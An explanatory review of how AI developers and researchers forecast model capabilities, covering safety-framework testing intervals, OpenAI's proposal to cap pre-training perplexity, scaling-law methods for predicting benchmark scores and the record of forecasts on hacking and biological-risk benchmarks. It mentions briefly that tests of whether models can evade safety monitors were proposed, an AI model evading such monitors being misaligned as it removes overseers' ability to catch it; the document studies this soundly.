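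Other companies chose different intervals. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. DeepMind called these early warning evaluations because they were meant to flag a model before it reached a "critical capability level" at which it could cause severe harm without extra safeguards.

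The choice between testing after every twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase in compute matters less than it seems to. Starting from the model with a 0.14% success rate, the rate at the next test would be 0.47% after a twofold increase, 1.3% after a fourfold increase and 2.1% after a sixfold increase. If the developer waited for a hundredfold increase, it would be 19%. Any of the three shorter intervals prevents the worst surprises in this example. Once a developer tests that often, the size and quality of the test matter at least as much as the interval. A test of 1,000 tasks would be about as likely to record a success at a rate of 0.14% as a test of 100 tasks would be at 1.3%, so evaluators using the larger test would get their warning one fourfold increase in compute earlier.

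The companies also found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that it did. Buffers are meant for such cases, but this one also shows that capability thresholds are less precise than they look in a written policy.

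Anthropic (2026) rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, citing what it had learned about the original's strengths and shortcomings over more than two years. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to stop training whenever the required safeguards weren't ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own plans. It centres on Risk Reports and sets rules for their timing, publication and outside review. When Anthropic introduced these reports in February, it planned to publish one every three to six months.

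A schedule based on effective compute depends on someone estimating that compute correctly, and may miss improvements that come from neither more computation nor better pre-training. A calendar schedule avoids the estimate, but each interval covers a larger increase in effective compute when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, six months covers about a threefold increase. If it grows a hundredfold a year, six months covers a tenfold increase.

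The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, gave the rewrite a mixed review in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. GovAI notes that 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and hopes they will copy the Risk Reports. It also worries that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about a company's constraints to promises the company won't keep. That seems right, but a published report informs people outside the company without guaranteeing that anyone inside will stop in time.

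### The proposal to set limits by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a way to set limits using perplexity, or equivalently pre-training loss, which is the smoothest measure available. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He suggested common limits on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring what AI systems do.

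Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, broadened this into a proposal for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that each step past a threshold would require proof of adequate safeguards, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the models. They did not say where to set it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

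Loss is attractive as a warning sign because developers can forecast it before an expensive training run, and it stays informative after models get every question on a benchmark right. But it is hard to know which loss corresponds to which ability. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives Pachocki's figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expected further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68.

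Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on that axis. He had made much the same objection to perplexity charts in 2021, and these figures don't resolve it. OpenAI learned that 0.76 was enough for groundbreaking mathematics only by training a model that reached it. Pachocki did make a forecast about the next range, but he didn't name a particular ability, so a safety team couldn't use it to decide what to test for.

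Pretraining loss also departed from its earlier trend. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on text from the company's own codebase. From 2022 until early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After the trend changed in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A company that tests every six months would now see a drop of about 0.078 between tests instead of 0.011.

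This is consistent with scaling laws, which don't involve dates. A smooth relationship between compute and performance can't give people much warning if developers suddenly spend more or find better methods.

The break might be partly an artefact. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that Toby Ord is suspicious of the measurements, and that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the pattern. He also notes a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

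More importantly, he observes that pre-training loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved enormously over those almost three years. He attributes nearly all of that progress to later stages of training and the shift to models that reason before they answer. Anyone who had relied on the loss for warning would have concluded that the models had improved little.

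Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, based his reply on this gap. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed OpenAI's disclosure, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss doesn't measure reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as coding and solving science problems and get feedback on the results.

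*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

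A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one. An upper bound would be much more useful to someone who wants a warning.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) likewise attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the delay to find better training methods.

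Limits on raw compute would have a similar gap. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training, far below outside estimates. Better algorithms had compensated for the lower compute, so an outsider who counted only operations would have underestimated how quickly the models were improving.

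The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, looked at the simplest version of the idea, a ban of a few months on training models below the current loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki had raised himself. Loss is hard to compare between companies, it is only distantly related to tests that people can act on, it doesn't measure progress after pre-training, and nobody knows how low it can go.

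They add that companies could game the limit. A model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite. Auditors would easily catch this trick but might miss subtler ones. It may even be unclear what counts as cheating, for example if a company changes its tokenizer or trains its models to predict several tokens at once.

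Larsen and colleagues also worry that a policy meant to gain time could produce a much sharper rise in capabilities than steady progress would have. If it stops companies from training better models but not from inventing better methods, unused improvements will pile up. A company that breaks the rules, or a thief who steals the methods, could then catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because a delay is useful unless the later surge does more harm than the extra time does good, and governments or companies could lift the limits gradually. They would prefer that it also restrict work on new training methods.

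Faisal's headline, in which Anthropic says OpenAI's limit "won't work", overstates the disagreement. Pachocki had proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements, and Kaplan wrote of drawbacks that a complete system would need to mitigate. According to Faisal, Kaplan suggested replacing a single cap on loss with three measures: a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wanted outside auditors to work inside the companies, since they can't check models they can't access.

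Kaplan's measures are closer to what people fear, but they give less warning. A developer can forecast a model's loss before training begins, whereas it can test whether the model evades a monitor only after training it. By then, the developer may already be using the model internally.

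## Why task scores are harder to predict than loss, and the methods tried

Developers would usually rather forecast what a model will be able to do than forecast its loss, but this is much harder. A year after the mirage paper, its three authors and six colleagues tried to explain why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They traced multiple-choice scores back to the probabilities used to calculate them, and found that the relationship with training compute weakened mainly when the right answer's probability was compared with those of specific wrong answers. They published the final version in 2025 at ICML, a machine learning conference.

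### How a multiple-choice score loses its trend

Evaluators often run multiple-choice tests without asking the model to write anything. They look up the probability the model gives to each option and calculate the score in four steps:

1. Take the log-probability of the correct option, which is the negative of the loss on it.
2. Undo the logarithm to get the option's probability out of everything the model could have written.
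3. Divide this by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the correct option's share.
4. Give the model 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

Schaeffer and colleagues calculated these quantities for five families of open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on twelve standard benchmarks. They included many checkpoints from partway through training. For each question, they calculated the correlation, from −1 to 1, between each quantity and training compute within a family.

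On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities keeps the models in the same order, so the rank correlations didn't change. But that share fell to about 40% after the third step, and fell further after the fourth. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

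The cause is that the probabilities of the wrong options change too. They tend to rise with compute, like that of the right answer, but not at the same rate. In this invented example, a question has four options:

| Model | Right answer | Most tempting wrong answer | Other two, each | Right answer's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1% | 1% | 40% | Correct |
| Medium | 6% | 8% | 2% | 33% | Wrong |
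| Large | 18% | 8% | 2% | 60% | Correct |

The right answer's probability triples from each model to the next, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The medium model still gets the question wrong because one wrong answer has become more likely than the right one. A forecaster who tracked only the right answer's probability could not have predicted this.

Averaging over many questions helps less than one might expect. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that shifts in probability between wrong options don't simply cancel out, because a shift changes the score only if one of those options was close to beating the right answer. The average probability of wrong answers is therefore a poor guide to accuracy.

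The Brier score, where lower is better, doesn't solve the problem because it still depends on the wrong options. In the example it goes from 0.48 to 0.67 to 0.24, so it also gets worse before it improves. On the real benchmarks, it followed compute about as poorly as the right answer's share did. This qualifies the 2023 paper, in which switching to the Brier score made LaMDA's jumps disappear, because a smoother curve may still be hard to extrapolate.

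A weak correlation with compute can also make scores look harder to predict than they are. If every model in a family gets a question right, accuracy on it doesn't vary with compute but is easy to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues made no forecasts. They suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option on every question, but don't know whether this would work. Across cases where the right answer had the same probability, the wrong answers' probabilities varied by several orders of magnitude.

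### Predicting the loss first and the score second

The most common forecasting method uses a scaling law to predict the planned model's loss, then uses a second fitted curve to convert that loss into a predicted accuracy.

Samir Gadre and colleagues used a version of this in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). They trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and predicted the loss of two larger runs from experiments that used 300 times less compute. One of the larger runs was a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, about 32 times the compute-optimal amount. For the second step, they related perplexity to the average error rate across many tasks, because individual tasks were harder to predict. An average helps someone choose a training method, but a safety team wants to know about one particular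 ability. Gwern had raised the same problem with smooth overall curves in 2021.

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Akshita Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict scores on individual tests. They trained a "ladder" of small models and measured the loss on each test's own answers instead of general loss. From this they forecast the scores of two larger models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. The forecasts were within 2 percentage points on four of the eight tests, including MMLU, and off by 4 points on average. An error of 4 points hardly matters for a model that scores 70%, but it matters a lot when researchers want to know whether a model can do the task at all.

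Errors can grow in the second step, when the forecast loss is converted to accuracy. Suppose accuracy on a test rises from 27% to 73% along the usual S-curve as the loss falls by 0.2. Near the middle of that range, an error of 0.05 in the forecast loss leads to an error of about 12 percentage points in the forecast accuracy.

The clearest advance prediction in this research was of loss. In 2026 the Marin project released Delphi, a family of open models trained by one recipe at many compute budgets. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one of the models, reports that the team registered a forecast of the largest run's loss in advance. That run trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. The forecast was made using 300 times less compute than the run itself, and the final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast.

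Marin used a two-step forecast for MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, a coding test, which predicted the underlying probabilities and then converted them into scores. Delphi models trained with less than about $10^{21}$ operations score close to chance on such tests even while the probabilities improve, so Marin couldn't use them to work out the curve relating probabilities to scores. The team took that curve from other developers' models instead. This assumes that the same probabilities produce the same scores in those models as in Delphi. It also requires that someone has already trained models good enough to trace the curve, which wouldn't be true of an ability that no model has yet shown.

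### Predicting scores directly from compute

Researchers at Apple argued that forecasters would do better to leave out the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, then fitted this formula to each of twelve benchmarks:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

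Here $C$ is training compute, $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the benchmark, and $Q$ is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. For example, a model that gets 40% on a four-option test has a $Q$ of 0.2. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, a model with 6.7 times the compute will have a $Q$ of 0.33, which is about 50% on the original scale.

This has the same form as the mirage paper's formula for exact matches, with compute in place of model size. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had also used a power law of this kind to predict the model's average success on coding problems.

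Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to the runs that used less compute and predicted the results of held-out runs with up to 6.7 times as much. The error averaged 2 percentage points and was largest on GSM8K, at 5.6 points. When they compared methods, the direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average, and two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. The two-step method often fit the smaller models very closely but predicted the larger ones poorly, which the researchers attribute to errors that build up from one step to the next.

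But they fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. For GPT-3's addition scores, this rule would have excluded all six smaller models, whose scores gave a poor forecast with the mirage paper's formula. Krajewski and colleagues show that once an ability has appeared, its score can be easy to predict over a modest increase in compute, but they can't predict when an ability will appear.

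The fit also depends on the training data. For models trained on C4, a collection of web text, results on eight general tests still followed the formula, but the models did no better than chance at coding and mathematics. A forecaster who changes the data mixture between the small runs and the large one may be extending the wrong curve.

### Finding a trend among scores near zero

To predict a new ability, a forecaster has to get information from models that almost always fail. One way is to let them try many times, so that even tiny success rates can be measured. In 2024 Shengding Hu and colleagues had a model attempt each problem until it succeeded. But the average number of attempts needed rises quickly as the success rate falls, from 1,000 at a 0.1% success rate to 100,000 at 0.001%.

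Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how far ahead repeated attempts let people predict. They used tasks where the model has to write out a solution, which earlier research on scaling had mostly neglected. They gave Pythia models 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a harder set of competition problems, and measured the pass rate, meaning the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Their simplest formula was

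$$-\ln(\text{pass rate}) = E + \frac{B}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $C$ is training compute and the other constants depend on $k$. On GSM8K with one attempt, $E$ was about 2. Read literally, this means that no amount of compute would get these models past $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. With 100 or more attempts, $E$ was roughly zero and the models improved faster with compute. The ceiling describes the Pythia models and not language models in general, since the largest Delphi model scores 25.9%.

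They then held out the largest Pythia model's result and predicted it from models trained with less compute. With 1 or 100 attempts, the forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models trained with at least about 1/100 of the target's compute. Even then, the error was about 10% of the logarithm of the pass rate, so for a model with a true pass rate of 3%, the forecast could be anywhere from about 2% to 4%.

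They also tried predicting the pass rate from the probability that a model gives to a reference solution. The constants in this formula were much more stable, and hardly changed even when they fitted it to models with 100,000 times less compute than the target. But the forecasts were no better overall. The formula also requires the target model's own probability for the solution, which anyone who hasn't trained the model yet would have to forecast too.

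In 2024, Snell and colleagues tried training the models a little on the task itself. A model that gets nothing right might start to succeed after seeing some examples, and a more capable one might need fewer of them. They fine-tuned a family of models on different amounts of task data and fitted a law that included the amount of data as a variable. Setting that amount to zero gives a forecast for larger models without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is a form of elicitation, so developers could also use the method to anticipate what a user might get out of a model by fine-tuning it.

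### Giving weak models hints

The most impressive long-range forecasts come from making the test easier. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues at Stanford gave models part of the solution, so that even small ones got some problems right. They could then see how a model's score depended on its size and the amount of help.

The researchers tried three kinds of hint. The first gives the model the beginning of a worked solution. The second gives it the whole solution with some words hidden. The third uses a teacher, which is a stronger model that is given the solution. As the weaker model writes, the researchers combine its predictions for the next token with the teacher's, and the hint level sets how much weight the teacher's predictions get.

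Without hints, Delphi models scored close to zero on GSM8K until about $10^{22}$ training operations. When shown half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least $9 \times 10^{18}$ operations scored above 7%. Scores rose smoothly with the amount of help, and bigger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones.

van Adrichem and colleagues fitted one formula to all the results:

$$\text{accuracy} = \max\big(F,\; B + (A - B)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big)$$

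The function $\sigma$ is an S-curve that rises from 0 to 1, $C$ is the base-10 logarithm of compute, and $H$ is the hint level. $F$ is the flat stretch where a model is still failing, and $A$ and $B$ are the top and bottom of the S-curve. Hints and compute are interchangeable in the formula. If $\beta_1$ were 2 and $\beta_2$ were 4, for example, a hint level of 0.5 would have the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. To predict how a larger model will do on the original test, the forecaster enters that model's compute and sets $H$ to zero.

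The team predicted the GSM8K score of the Delphi model trained with $10^{23}$ operations to within 3 points of the true 25.9%, using a teacher and only Delphi models trained with up to $10^{20}$ operations. An ordinary fit to the same small models predicted a score 13 points too low, and its prediction was still 12 points too low when it included models trained with up to $10^{22}$ operations.

They also tested the simpler hints, which don't need a teacher, on families of finished models from Alibaba and Google, using AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Across all the families and tests, including Delphi, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Part of the improvement comes from cases where the ordinary method fails badly. For example, it used the two smallest Qwen2.5 models to predict that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100%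 on AIME, but that model got 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

Forecasts with a teacher were more accurate when the team trained several Delphi models at most budgets instead of using only the original run at each. Averaged over nine choices of small models, the error fell from 10.2 points to 3.3. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that identical models can end up performing differently. When the target had more than ten times the compute, Delphi forecasts using the simpler hints were too low with hidden words and too high with partial solutions, so averaging the two helped.

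### Borrowing information from other models and from experts

Some methods don't require a new family of small models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one from 2024, in which Ruan and colleagues looked for a few underlying skills in the benchmark scores of public models. They assumed that a handful of skills, such as reasoning and coding, explain most of a model's results, and that developers differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into those skills. If so, a forecaster can combine results from many companies' models, estimate how each family's skills grow with compute, and use those skills to predict performance on a harder task.

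This takes few resources and provides many more data points than a single model family does, but it needs a good number of models that already do better than chance. The scores may also mislead, because newer models may have had more training on the tested tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier research which found that such training can make scores look more predictable while confounding the effect of scale with that of release date.

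*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network, trained on public checkpoints, that predicts a model's later task scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. This method doesn't require choosing a curve shape in advance. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-curve, and it also worked on model families that weren't in its training data. The improvement is useful, though the S-curve was already fairly accurate on these tasks.

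Patel and colleagues measured a model's predictions for each token of an expert's solution. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the key steps as it reads them. For each token, they calculated quantities such as the model's uncertainty and whether the expert's choice was among its top five predictions. They combined these with different ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 possible measures.

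They tested the method on the training run of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. For each of ten multiple-choice tests, they used checkpoints up to step 80,000 to predict the score at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much training. Predictions from their measures were off by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a fit based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. But their method had the smallest error on only five of the ten tests, and on OpenBookQA it was off by 6.9 points while the compute fit was almost exactly right. These results come from a single run, so they don't show that the same curves would hold between a small model and a large one.

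The same idea worked well for ranking models. Patel and colleagues compared 18 models on six hard reasoning tests, holding some out while they chose how to combine the measures. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on general web text.

Even loss on the right text can fail to show which of several weak models is better. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models that all scored close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and ranked them by their loss on the reference solutions. The ranking was slightly worse than chance. On AIME it was better than chance, but worse than a ranking based on two or three attempts at each problem. People had hoped that smooth measures like loss on the correct answer would reveal progress before scores began to rise.

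### How often the trends fail

The successful studies may give too favourable an impression, because researchers often choose tests on which small models already show a trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the 46 tasks in Gadre's study and looked at them one at a time. They checked whether the score followed a simple function of the loss $L$:

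$$\text{score} = b + a\,e^{cL}$$

Only 18 of the tasks (39%) improved in this smooth, predictable way. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising sharply.

Some of the other 61% may still be predictable. A task whose scores stay flat and then rise fails this test even if an S-curve would fit them well, and noisy scores might become clearer with more questions. But a forecaster has to choose a formula before seeing the large model's score, and these results give little reason to trust the simplest one on a new task.

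The trends also changed with details that seem minor, such as the text used to measure loss. To compare models trained on different data, researchers need to measure their loss on the same text. When Lourie and colleagues used web text, models trained on two different collections followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. When they used computer code instead, one collection looked much better than the other. On another test, changing the text reversed which collection looked better.

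They then compared ten tasks that also appeared in a second study, and three showed clearly different trends between the two. Some failures to find a trend therefore come from the experimental setup rather than the ability being tested. Scores on CommonsenseQA went up and down in Gadre's data but followed a clean trend in the other study, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had no visible trend in the second study, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

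Badly trained small models can also make forecasts inaccurate, even forecasts of loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of larger ones, up to 268 million. They varied the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training, and kept the best combination at each size. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations per size, they saw no scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but gave poor forecasts, and with 256 it was accurate.

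Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few settings will therefore tend to underestimate small models and exaggerate the improvement from small to large. This could contribute to an apparent jump, although the study measured loss and didn't test that.

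Lourie and colleagues also found that good tuning didn't make forecasts far beyond the data reliable. They repeated the fit with separate sets of 128 runs at each small size. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out, because estimates of the lowest loss that scaling could reach varied widely between sets.

They therefore recommend using small experiments to compare designs, not to predict abilities. If two models train on the same data, the one with the lower loss usually has better abilities, even if nobody knows in advance which ones. This no longer holds when the data differs, and they don't think forecasts of task scores are reliable enough to use instead.

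### Predictions and retrodictions

Most of these studies are retrodictions. The researchers hid the larger models' results from the formula, but the models already existed or were part of the same project. The main long-range tests were:

| Study | What it predicted | Increase in compute | Error | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin | Loss of the largest Delphi model | 300 times | 0.2% | Registered in advance |
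| Krajewski and colleagues | Twelve benchmark scores | Up to 6.7 times | 2 points on average | Held-out runs |
| Patel and colleagues | Ten benchmark scores | About 18 times | 2.4 points on average | Later checkpoints of one run |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | GSM8K pass rate | About 100 times | About 10% of the logarithm | Existing model |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | GSM8K score, using a teacher | 1,000 times | Under 3 points | Existing model |

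Hiding the final score keeps researchers from fitting a formula to it, but they can still try several formulas and keep the one that works. Krajewski and colleagues chose their formula partly because they had noticed in early exploration that the logarithm of accuracy followed a straight line. Patel and colleagues guarded against this problem better by testing each of their 80 measures on the later part of the early checkpoints and choosing among them before looking at the final score.

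The choice of tests also matters. Van Adrichem and colleagues left out of their main results any combination of model family and test on which every model scored zero, because the prediction would be trivial. They also left out combinations on which every model scored above zero. A safety team wouldn't know in advance which tests to leave out. It would also want to see the cases where even the largest model fails, because these would show how often the method predicts an ability that never appears.

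Even so, the Delphi result comes close to what Wei asked for in reply to the mirage paper, a prediction of a large model's score on the usual metric from small models that mostly fail. It is also close to the experiment Christiano proposed in 2022, except that he wanted a forecaster who had not seen the answer.

Giving hints requires a correct worked solution to every problem. These solutions are easy to find for school mathematics, but van Adrichem and colleagues expect them to become scarcer as models take on harder problems. They haven't tried the method on safety tests or on tasks that take many steps, though they suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish. Someone would first have to produce that attempt, which may be something nobody should do if the task is dangerous.

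## How well frontier and dangerous capabilities have been forecast

Most public forecasts of AI progress extend the trend in the best results over time or rely on the forecasters' judgement, rather than starting from a family of small models. These forecasts are made before the results are known, whereas most of the small-model studies were retrodictions.

Forecasting accuracy depends partly on what forecasters are trying to predict. The average score across many benchmarks tends to change steadily, while the score on a single benchmark can depend on a new prompting method or on how hard people try to raise it. Predicting a real-world effect also requires knowing how benchmark scores relate to that effect.

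### The contests of 2021 to 2023

Steinhardt's 2021 forecasting competition, which Bowman cited, ran on the prediction platform Hypermind. The best model at the time scored about 7% on MATH, and the forecasters predicted 52% by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised by how bold the forecast was and wasn't sure that his own range would have reached 50%. A Google model scored 50.3% in 2022.

The forecasting platform may have contributed to the error. In the comments on *AI forecasting one year in*, one contestant complained that it limited how uncertain a forecast could be, though he thought 50.3% would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Another reader pointed out that the only MATH results available to the forecasters came from models that had used neither chain-of-thought prompting nor a vote among several answers. Google's model used both, so the forecasters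 had failed to anticipate better elicitation as well as better models.

Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he compared them with those of Hypermind, the forecasting site Metaculus, and a tournament that included AI experts and people with strong general forecasting records. The forecasts for 2023 were better than those for 2022.

### Six ways to forecast agents

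Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods of predicting the best score on a benchmark. Each method starts from either training compute or release date. Two of them go straight from there to the score. The other four first predict a measure of general ability, $z$, and then convert it into a score:

$$z = cx + d, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(ez + f)$$

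Here $x$ is the release date or the logarithm of compute, $\sigma$ is the usual S-curve, and the other letters are fitted constants. One measure of general ability is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two models' answers. The other, PC-1, is the single number that best summarises how models differ across a set of benchmarks.

The researchers fitted each method to older models and used it to predict newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. For the best models of their time, the typical (root-mean-square) errors in percentage points were:

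| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date is probably a good predictor because it reflects both growing compute and better algorithms. But the method assumes that both trends continue at the same pace. The backtest also included few leading models, and some of its test periods lasted only two months, so it is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

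Pimpale and colleagues chose to predict Elo ratings from models' release dates, then benchmark scores from Elo, since nearly every leading model has an Elo rating. In early 2025 they used this method to forecast scores on three agent benchmarks for January 2026. SWE-Bench Verified consists of real programming problems, Cybench of hacking exercises, and RE-Bench of machine learning research tasks on which a human expert baseline scores 1.

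"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" made separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation because the scores can differ greatly. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% with the paper's simple tools and 62.2% with the best public setup. For January 2026, the paper predicted 54% with weak elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation.

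Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results at the end of 2025, along with the median predictions of 421 people who answered a survey around the end of 2024. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Best at end of 2024 | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Best at end of 2025 |
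|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The SWE-Bench forecasts were off by 6 and 7 points, but a forecast of no progress after 2024 would have been off by only 9. RE-Bench separates the two groups more clearly. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best score to reach 1 around December 2026, about a year too late, although their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Their data for that benchmark came from tests with little elicitation. The final score is also a bit uncertain, because it covers only five of the seven tasks.

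The survey respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. They predicted a score of 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They predicted 60% on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, but the best model scored 72.6%.

These predictions succeeded in a limited sense, but they don't meet Gwern's challenge to the smooth metrics, because nobody predicted when an ability would first appear. The forecasters either extrapolated from ordinary scores that were already well above zero or used their judgement.

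### Hacking and biological weapons

Both groups made poor forecasts for Cybench, the benchmark closest to a dangerous capability. The best result at the end of 2025 came from Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic had set up. A test that small has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance probably doesn't explain why the forecasts were 16 and 20 points too low.

Epoch AI read the reasons that some respondents gave for their forecasts. Some hadn't extended the earlier trend and just thought the tasks sounded hard. Many also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because these might bring more scrutiny, so their forecasts depended on what they thought companies would publish as well as on what they thought models could do.

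Elicitation may explain the statistical forecast's error. Pimpale and colleagues forecast Cybench scores of 55% with weak elicitation and 66% with strong elicitation, a much smaller gap than in their SWE-Bench forecasts. They thought the gap was small because people had put far less effort into getting good Cybench results. If people later made that effort, scores could rise faster than the old trend without any sudden change in the models.

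Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise two of the risk ratings it gives its own models, and both ratings rose. The median respondent had given a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would go from low to medium, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high.

An event with a forecast probability of 30% should happen fairly often, so this one result doesn't prove the respondents wrong, but their reasoning was partly mistaken. Many doubted that a model could invent a truly new threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They also didn't expect a model to give useful help to someone with basic training, which was another way to earn the high rating. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met this second condition.

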